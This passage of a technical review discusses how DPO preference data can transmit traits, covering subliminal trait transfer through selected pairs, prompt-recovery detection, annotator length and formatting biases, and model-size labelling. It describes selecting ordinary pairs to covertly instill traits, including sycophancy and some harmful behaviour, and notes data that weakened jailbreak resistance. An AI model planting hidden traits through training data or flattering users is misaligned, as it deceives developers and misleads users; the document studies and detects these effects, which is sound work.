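with both φ terms taken without an instruction. If training moves φ towards v, the implicit reward rises for every response that the instruction would have favoured, including responses to prompts unlike any in the data. A model trained on pairs that never mention owls can in this way come to behave as if someone had told it to love them.

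Shetty (2026), one of the co-authors, gives an informal version of their theorem in the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The theorem assumes that the approximation holds, that the model scoring the pairs resembles the reference policy, and that some mild conditions are met. Under these assumptions, any policy that comes close to minimising the DPO loss on high-scoring pairs has margins that correlate with those of the instructed model. The correlation has a fixed lower limit but need not be close to 1. Because the theorem concerns margins, it guarantees a direction of change in the implicit reward but does not determine how often the trait will appear in the model's text.

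The approximation is supported by measurements. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, notes that a transformer could in principle violate it badly. The slides describe a test on OLMo-1B that tabulated the log-probabilities of likely next tokens after many combinations of texts. A fixed number of dimensions captured 99% of the table, regardless of its size. Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, linearity for tokens implies linearity for whole responses, although the errors can add up.

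The slides leave open whether this structure explains the effect. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* raises a similar doubt about subliminal learning, suggesting that linear explanations may be popular partly because linear structure is easy to study. It also calls the experiments fragile. In the original work, for example, a preference for sequoias passed through number lists but not through code.

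### Selecting a trait from ordinary preference data

If the account is right, an existing preference dataset should contain subsets that teach traits nobody intended. To test this, Aden-Ali and colleagues scored the pairs in Tülu 2.5, a general dataset for training helpful assistants, and kept only the highest-scoring ones. This method, which they call logit-linear selection, leaves the labels as the original annotators or judges assigned them. According to Shetty, the scoring model was Olmo 2 7B Instruct, and the experiments kept the top tenth of pairs.

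For animal preferences, the researchers removed every example that mentioned the animal, trained a model on the remaining selected pairs, and counted how often it mentioned the animal in 1,000 answers to ten general-knowledge prompts. The model mentioned the animal more often after training, with no system prompt. In Shetty's example, a trained model asked about personal budgeting warned the user not to forget "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.

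The language experiment is harder to explain as a leftover association. The researchers used a system prompt to tell the scoring model to answer only in a given language, such as Spanish, and restricted the training data to English. The trained model nevertheless answered in Spanish. DPO on English text cannot have taught it any Spanish, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that this kind of training can also induce other behaviour, some of it harmful.

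The selected pairs also worked on models from other families, unlike the original number lists. Stanford's slides cite a case in which lists written by GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of that model but not to Qwen2.5. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. The judge's animal did affect which lists it favoured, but these were not the lists that would have passed the trait to the student. On the log-linear account, transfer between families requires models to have similar vectors ψ for the same text. Their vectors may be much more similar for ordinary conversations, which have meaning, than for number lists.

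### Following the labels or following the selection

In theory, DPO could pass on such a trait exactly. Suppose a judge votes on every pair, with the log-odds of each vote equal to beta times the score. Its reward for a response is then β ln( P(r | s, p) / P(r | p) ). Using this in the formula for the best policy, with the uninstructed model as the reference policy, gives

π*(r | p) = P(r | p) × P(r | s, p) / P(r | p) = P(r | s, p)

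So the exact optimum gives every response the same probability as the instructed model does. This would happen even if the pairs never mentioned the trait.

The experiments did not use votes of this kind. In the number-list experiment, the list with the higher score was always labelled as preferred, whether the difference was 0.01 or 5. Such labels amount to a unanimous preference, which gives DPO no finite margin to reproduce. The results can therefore show that DPO moved a model in the direction of the labels, but not that it matched their frequencies.

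With logit-linear selection, the trait comes from the choice of pairs. The same dataset can yield one subset that favours owls and another that favours Spanish, but it seems wrong to say that the full set of labels teaches both. For each pair that favours owls, the dataset may contain another that does the opposite, and selection removes it. The labels in the chosen subset do contain a regularity, and DPO trains the model to follow it. Swapping those labels would make every score negative, so on this account, training should push the model away from the trait.

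Developers also select pairs by score, as in the offline data for Apertus 1.5. But the judge for that data rated quality and did not compare its own probabilities with and without a hidden instruction. If Kim and Choi's estimate applies to such a judge, any trait peculiar to it would account for only a small part of its scores.

### The effect of adapter size

Developers often train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a model, instead of all the model's parameters. The adapter's rank sets its size. Earlier work had found that subliminal learning from number lists fails with the smallest adapters and when training all parameters. Experiments from July 2026 traced these failures to training settings. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, small adapters picked up the trait from 10,000 lists. Larger adapters needed many more, and training all parameters needed up to a million. Repeating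 the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times helped less than adding new ones.

DPO on selected pairs showed the opposite trend. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model was trained on the top 5% of pairs for an owl preference, again with the learning rate tuned at each rank and incoherent models excluded. The larger the adapter, the more often the model mentioned owls in its stories. The same trend appeared in answers to everyday questions, but not when the model had to name its favourite animal in one word. The researchers have no explanation yet. The comparison also involved different models and animals, so DPO did not necessarily cause the reversal.

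Another test applied DPO to the number lists themselves, with a list from the animal-loving model as the chosen response and one from the ordinary model as the rejected response. Training on about 26,000 pairs had almost no effect at any rank, while training on about 250,000 transferred the trait at every rank. Weak signals in unselected pairs seem to need a lot of data to show up in what a model writes.

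The same experiments show that a trait can change a model's probabilities before it appears in the model's text. In one SFT run on 500,000 lists, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but for about a thousand steps the model almost never gave "cat" as its favourite animal. This was because the sampling method discarded unlikely tokens, including "cat" until its probability had risen enough.

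### Unselected labels from four countries

Testing whether ordinary human labels carry hidden traits requires pairs that nobody has selected for a trait. *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, a small Stanford study, used PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries. The researchers trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO, one each on ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy had about 600 pairs from conversations without a political or moral theme. The researchers tested whether a model trained on Chilean ratings, for example, would answer opinion surveys more like Chileans do.

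It did not. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched survey results from each country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the match with the model's own country to its average match with the other three:

| Training country | Advantage on own country's opinions |
|---|---|
| United States | +0.022 |
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| Chile | −0.033 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |

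All four confidence intervals include zero. Every model matched American and British opinion best, whichever country its raters came from, so the base model probably accounts for most of the pattern.

The two models differed slightly in style. The American model used more colons, fewer question marks and a more varied vocabulary than the British one. These were the only three of the 22 measured features that differed reliably, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. A classifier given all 22 features identified which model had written a text 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Even a real difference might not come from the labels, because the conversations also differed between countries.

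The researchers call the study preliminary, and it could have missed a modest effect. In the earlier calculation, the sum of 25,000 pairs with a component of 0.02 each had a correlation of 0.95 with the trait. With 600 pairs the correlation would be 0.44, and unselected pairs would presumably have much weaker components than selected ones. The result is evidence against strong transfer of national opinions through a few hundred neutral ratings, but only weak evidence about datasets a thousand times larger.

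### Recovering the trait from the data

A trait that exists only in the sum of the pairs can't be found by reading them individually. To find such a trait, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, keep the model fixed and search for the system prompt that gives the lowest training loss on the data. If an instructed model wrote the data, then with unlimited examples no other prompt can give a lower loss than the original instruction. This is because the expected loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the instructed model and the model under the candidate prompt, which is zero when the two prompts are the same.

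SALVE works in stages because it is impossible to try every prompt. It first uses gradient descent to optimise a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that replaces the words in a system prompt. It then has the model write out its system prompt in words. The first attempt may be generic or wrong, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss.

When the number lists came from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. A model given the recovered prompts as instructions named that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instructions and about 5% for the default prompt. Seven established text-optimisation methods never recovered the animal's name, but an earlier method that also asks the model to describe a soft prompt recovered it in 17 of 20 cases.

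SALVE also recovered the trait from lists that barely changed the favourite animal of two Llama 3 models after the usual training. The recovered prompts often named the target animal. The same models did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 arbitrary tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. The lists therefore contained the trait even though the usual training did not transfer it, so normal behaviour after training is weak evidence that a model's training data was clean.

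For preference data, SALVE minimises the DPO loss instead. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from Tülu 2.5. One of the two target traits was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the user. They ran the search three times on each of five models. An LLM read each recovered prompt and guessed how the training would change a model's behaviour, and another LLM checked the guesses against the true trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three prompts revealed the trait. One prompt included "I will only compliment you", followed by a warning about carbohydrates. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never pointed to either trait, which suggests that the selection had introduced the traits.

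The invented detail about carbohydrates shows a weakness of the method, since someone who did not know the answer could not tell which part of the prompt came from the data. A single prompt can also describe only a dataset's most prominent effect. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on datasets that researchers had built to carry a hidden trait, and left naturally occurring cases to future work.

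## Evidence from real annotators and working datasets

In ordinary preference data nobody planted a bias, so the only way to find any bias is to compare what the labels favour with what the trained model does. Ai2's MultiPref dataset suits this because it identifies the annotator behind each vote. Two crowd workers and two experts, from a pool of 227 annotators, judged each of its 10,461 pairs. Excluding ties, they cast 30,847 votes.

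### Length and Markdown in human labels

Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref to study two attributes that a program can read from the text. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one, and as formatted if it contained Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. They then trained models with DPO at a beta of 0.1:

| | Length | Markdown |
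|---|---|---|
| Votes in which only one response has the attribute | 59% | 26% |
| Share of those votes for that response | 73% | 73% |
| Log-odds | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before and after DPO | 289 → 385 tokens | 58% → 62% of answers |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after DPO | 310 → 378 tokens | 56% → 57% of answers |

The annotators favoured longer answers and Markdown equally, but the models changed only in length. Qwen's answers grew by 96 tokens, many times the variation between training runs. Its Markdown rate rose by 3.5 percentage points, within the 5.3-point margin of error. At the exact optimum, a log-odds of 0.98 would multiply the odds of a formatted answer by exp(9.8), or about 18,000, whereas the measured rise multiplied them by about 1.16.

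Part of the difference comes from how often the two responses in a pair differ in each attribute. Of every 100 votes, about 43 favour a longer response and 16 a shorter one, a net 27 votes for length. For Markdown the figures are 19 and 7, a net 12 votes. This roughly twofold gap is too small to explain the whole difference. Training may also change length more readily because a model can stop after any sentence, so many small changes in the probability of stopping add up.

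### The held-out gap

A model can learn a preference for Markdown without writing more of it. To detect this, Ferrara and colleagues kept back 3,035 votes on prompts that were not in the training data, and checked how often the implicit reward ranked the two responses as the annotator had. They calculated this accuracy separately for pairs in which only one response contained Markdown and for pairs in which both or neither did:

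held-out gap = accuracy on pairs that differ in the attribute − accuracy on pairs that do not

A preference for Markdown helps to predict votes only on pairs that differ in Markdown, so learning it creates a gap in accuracy between those pairs and the rest. After DPO, the gap was 6.6 percentage points for Qwen and 6.7 for Llama, although neither model wrote reliably more Markdown. BA-DPO, which models the annotators' bias separately from the policy, closed Qwen's gap almost completely and halved Llama's. For length, the gaps after DPO were 12.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama.

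The gap shows the direction of a learned preference but not its size, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. The gap can therefore appear before the text changes much. Suppose that most margins on new pairs lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.02 towards Markdown then reverses the ranking of some pairs, but at a beta of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of writing Markdown by only exp(0.2), or 1.22.

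This is the clearest case of DPO being faithful in one sense but not the other. The implicit reward ranks unseen answers partly by the annotators' preference for Markdown, while the model writes much as it did before. In the signature experiment the mismatch went the other way, and the model's text almost always followed the preference even though the implicit reward had only partly learned it.

Some of the Markdown gap could instead be a length gap, since formatted answers may also tend to be longer. In support of this, a correction aimed only at length moved Qwen's Markdown gap from 6.6 to −3.9 points. Neither the gap nor the labels can be used to separate bias from quality.

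In an earlier set of Qwen runs, DPO's implicit reward matched 64.0% of votes on pairs that differed in length, but only 52.1% on pairs of similar length. Always picking the longer response would have matched about 73% of votes in the first group. With BA-DPO, the two figures were 52.6% and 51.6%. Apart from length, this small model's implicit reward captured very little that helped predict the annotators' votes.

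### Corrections for length

R-DPO, a method from 2024, adds an allowance for length to the margin m, where |chosen| and |rejected| are the numbers of tokens:

−ln σ( m + α × ( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )

The allowance serves the same purpose as the bias term in BA-DPO, but a developer fixes its size in advance. With α at 0.005, 200 extra tokens add 1 to the log-odds that the longer response wins. If the longer response wins 73% of such comparisons, the allowance accounts for the whole preference, and the implicit reward can be equal for both responses. At the published value of 0.02, the same 200 tokens add 4 to the log-odds, which alone would imply a 98% win rate. To fit the actual rate of 73%, the implicit reward must be 3 higher for the shorter response.

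SamPO, also from 2024, changes how the margin adds up. It draws a random sample of tokens from the longer response, so that both responses contribute the same number of terms, k:

m = β × ( sum of k token log-ratios from chosen − sum of k token log-ratios from rejected )

Length-normalised DPO, the form that *Limite 1B* uses, takes an average over all the tokens instead:

m = β × ( ln[ π(chosen) / πref(chosen) ] / |chosen| − ln[ π(rejected) / πref(rejected) ] / |rejected| )

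Both methods remove the advantage that a longer response gains from having more tokens to add up, but the labels still favour longer answers.

Ferrara and colleagues compared R-DPO and SamPO with BA-DPO on MultiPref. They did not test length-normalised DPO there. The gap is in percentage points:

| Training | Qwen, tokens | Qwen, gap | Llama, tokens | Llama, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | – | 310 | – |
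| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, with individual deviations | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |

SamPO made Qwen's answers even longer than DPO did. This may be because a long chosen response builds up its margin more slowly when only some of its tokens count, so the pair keeps a high weight for longer. R-DPO removed most of the lengthening, but its negative gap suggests that the implicit reward had begun to favour short answers.

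BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. Length has no natural target, so whether that is the right amount is a matter of judgement. For Qwen, the learned bias settled at about 0.8, below the 0.99 in the labels, so part of the annotators' preference for longer answers still counts as quality. Ferrara and colleagues treat a gap near zero as the sign that a correction is sufficient. That is a reasonable convention, but if longer answers were better, an unbiased reward could also predict votes more accurately on pairs that differ in length.

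Suppressing one attribute may encourage another. When Ferrara and colleagues ran R-DPO at its published strength on Qwen, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before training. The Markdown rate, adjusted for length, rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. They conclude that the pressure on length had moved to formatting. The evidence is thin, because this was a single run and the model had collapsed, scoring lower with the judge model than before training. At the milder setting, the Markdown rate was 63%, within the margin of error of DPO's.

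### Labelling by model size

Many working datasets involve no human annotators. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) also did without an LLM judge. They paired responses from a small model with responses from an even smaller model of the same family, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They hypothesise that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model that already writes better than either of them.

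They first tested the idea on a property that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. The researchers then trained it in several ways:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
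| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number of headings, as expected from imitation. DPO with the same answers as the chosen responses raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The results with reversed labels and equal pairs rule out a general effect of DPO training. The model moved in the direction the labels favoured but went far beyond what they covered, since no annotator or rule had preferred 81 headings to three. Because the response with more headings won every comparison, there was no finite margin at which the labels would have balanced.

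The same extrapolation can be useful when the paired responses differ in quality. Geng and colleagues applied the method to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from Ai2, using about 265,000 pairs that ranked a response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model above one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on Ai2's own preference data, which had responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0. The GPT-4o labelling cost about $10,000.

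Across 21 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, Tülu's performance rose with the difference in quality between the paired models up to a point, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse. In those runs, both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this did harm because both were better than what Tülu could write.

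To check the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the 3B and 1.5B responses, and it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave about the same benchmark average, 62.9, but the model's answers to one set of test prompts were around 200 characters longer. Both datasets contained the same responses, so the extra length must have come from the labels or from variation between runs. Geng and colleagues attribute it to LLM judges' known preference for long answers.

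The size rule can also pass on a larger model's weaknesses. The next table gives scores for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Tülu scored 90.1 before DPO:

| Source of the pairs | Larger model | Smaller model | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
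| Tülu 3's own preference data | – | – | 79.1 |

Tülu's resistance to jailbreaking fell most with data from the only pair of models in which the larger was easier to jailbreak than the smaller, and Geng and colleagues suggest this is why. If they are right, labels that weren't meant to be about safety made the model less safe. But resistance also fell with the other datasets, including those from pairs in which the larger model was safer. The prompts, which were the same in all four datasets, probably contributed too.

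Geng and colleagues explain the method's success with a simple theoretical model, in which each teacher and the student are classifiers described by a vector of parameters. The average update to the student then points along

larger teacher's vector − smaller teacher's vector

with both vectors scaled to length 1. Errors that the teachers share cancel, as shared features do in a DPO update. Their remaining errors survive in the difference, but in a space with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own errors. Most pairs of teachers therefore improve the student, provided that training stops early enough.

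### Habits that identify the generator

This argument treats the errors that do not cancel as mostly harmless. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, object that two language models also differ in their stylistic habits. If the same model writes every chosen response, its habits recur throughout the dataset, and more data does not average them out.

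They measure the problem by asking how well a single surface feature, such as a bulleted list, predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses the feature in a share p of its responses and the smaller model in a share q, where p is greater than q. A simple classifier guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. When the two models use the feature independently, the classifier is right in these cases:

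- Only the chosen response has the feature, which happens with probability p(1 − q).
- Both or neither have it and the coin lands the right way, with probability ½[ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ].

Adding these and simplifying gives

accuracy = ½ + ½(p − q)

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the first case has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Ties have probability 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. Adding half of that, 0.19, to 0.56 gives an accuracy of 0.75, which matches the formula. The formula doesn't require the independence that Curci and colleagues assume, because any overlap between the two models' habits turns equal numbers of right and wrong guesses into ties.

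This pattern is strong by the standards of human labels. In the 62% of pairs where only one response has the feature, that response is chosen nine times out of ten, a log-odds of 2.2. MultiPref's annotators favoured length by less than half as much. Relabelling the pairs with a judge would only partly help. If the judge overturned 19.5% of the labels, as GPT-4o did for Geng and colleagues, and did so regardless of the feature, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%.

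An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses a marker 60 percentage points more often in mathematics and 60 points less often in code, and the dataset contains equal amounts of each, the marker does not predict the label overall. But within each subject it predicts the label 80% of the time, and a language model can tell the subject from the prompt.

Drawing responses from many models replaces p − q with its average over the pairs of models. This average can be close to zero if each model writes some chosen and some rejected responses, but it remains nonzero for features that better models tend to share, such as longer answers.

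### Single pairs compared with many generators

To test the theory, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset that Ai2 had built for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original responses came from many models, and an LLM judge had ranked them. The researchers built five new datasets, each with responses from a single pair of models, labelled by model size. Training on the original data raised the OLMo model's benchmark average by 4.80 percentage points. Training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best one raised it by only 0.67.

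The original data had the advantage of a judge as well as more generators. To separate the two, Curci and colleagues built another dataset from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows the average change in percentage points for four other models:

| Trained model | Single pairs | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators and a judge |
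|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators improved three of the four models, mainly at following instructions, but closed well under half of the gap to the original data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the nine generators also differed in quality from those in the single pairs. The three best generators wrote only chosen responses and the three worst only rejected ones, so a model that could recognise a response's tier from the writing could still predict every label.

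Evidence that models used such shortcuts is indirect. During training on single pairs, the implicit reward ranked far more pairs correctly than it did on the original data, yet benchmark scores hardly improved. Length was an obvious clue in some datasets. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in the original data. In pairs from OLMo 2 models, the chosen response was longer in fewer than half, and those pairs worked no better for the OLMo model. All the runs used length-normalised DPO, so length normalisation was not enough to make single pairs effective.

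Curci and colleagues therefore looked for differences in style. They recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and ways of marking the final answer, in responses to school mathematics problems. A logistic regression classifier using these features scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected responses for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 50%. They report no comparable score for the original data, and they did not remove the features and retrain, so the link between style and poor results is an inference.

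These results seem at odds with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single pairs matched Ai2's data on Tülu and on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but the two groups trained different models on responses from different generators. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were on average slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so length was less of a shortcut than in the Qwen3 pairs. Single-pair data was also sensitive to the learning rate, although Curci and colleagues searched lower rates to give it a fair chance. It seems that a single pair can work well, depending on how the two generators' responses typically differ. Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3, who used size labels for part of their data, found them complementary to a judge's labels.

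### Pairs labelled by a reward model

Developers can also have an explicit reward model choose the winner. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested how the labeller's biases affect a model trained with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table shows the labels' preferences, leaving out ties, and the average properties of Gemma 2 9B's answers after training:

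| Labeller | Longer response chosen | Response with more exclamation marks chosen | Characters per answer | Exclamation marks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 1,323 | 0.42 |
| GRM, 2B | 55% | 68% | 1,538 | 0.50 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 26% | 59% | 1,194 | 0.66 |
| GRM with edited neurons | 52% | 62% | 1,511 | 0.49 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 63% | 52% | 1,612 | 0.24 |
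| INF, 70B | 51% | 65% | 1,669 | 0.39 |

The length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character, reversed GRM's preference for long answers, and the trained model wrote shorter answers than before DPO. It also used more exclamation marks, even though the penalty had made the labels favour them less. This looks like the substitution that Ferrara and colleagues describe, but here the labels had not shifted towards the second attribute, exclamation marks. The increase was small, about one extra exclamation mark in every six answers.

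INF's labels preferred the longer response about half the time, yet the model trained on them gave the longest answers of all. The share doesn't measure how much longer or shorter the preferred responses were, so a few very long ones could outweigh many slightly shorter ones. Shinoda and colleagues also labelled responses from two different models but report a single set of shares, which may not match Gemma's data exactly. Even so, labels that favour longer and shorter responses equally often may still change the length of a model's answers.

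Their own remedy finds neurons in the reward model whose activity follows length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and holds those neurons at their typical values. It changed the trained model's style mildly. With GRM as the labeller, it raised Gemma's length-corrected win rate on one benchmark from 58.8% to 59.2%. The length penalty raised the corrected win rate to 61.5% but cut the uncorrected one from 57.2% to 50.0%.

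### Checks before and after training

A developer can look for shortcuts before training by fitting a classifier like Curci and colleagues' to surface features of the pairs. Both responses to a prompt should go in the same set, training or test, so that the classifier cannot benefit from having seen the prompt. The developer should also test each subject separately, because opposite patterns in different subjects can cancel out when the data are pooled. A high score shows that DPO could lower its loss without learning about quality, but not that it will. Some surface features also go with real quality, so someone who knows the task should inspect the features that drive the score.

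After training, the held-out gap shows whether the implicit reward has learned a particular attribute. Measuring it requires labelled pairs that were not in the training data, but no information about who labelled them. The two accuracies should appear alongside the gap, since a gap of zero is not reassuring if both are close to 50%. The gap does not measure the size of the effect, so developers also need to count how often the attribute appears in newly generated answers, as the Markdown result shows. Both tests work only for features that someone has thought to measure, so they would miss a trait like those that number lists can carry.

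When the classifier finds a shortcut, adding generators makes sense, but only if each one writes both chosen and rejected responses. Counting how often each generator's responses win would reveal the weakness in the three-tier dataset, where six of the nine models always won or always lost. Correcting it requires a judge, a human annotator or a task with checkable answers, so that a weaker model's answer can win when it is better.
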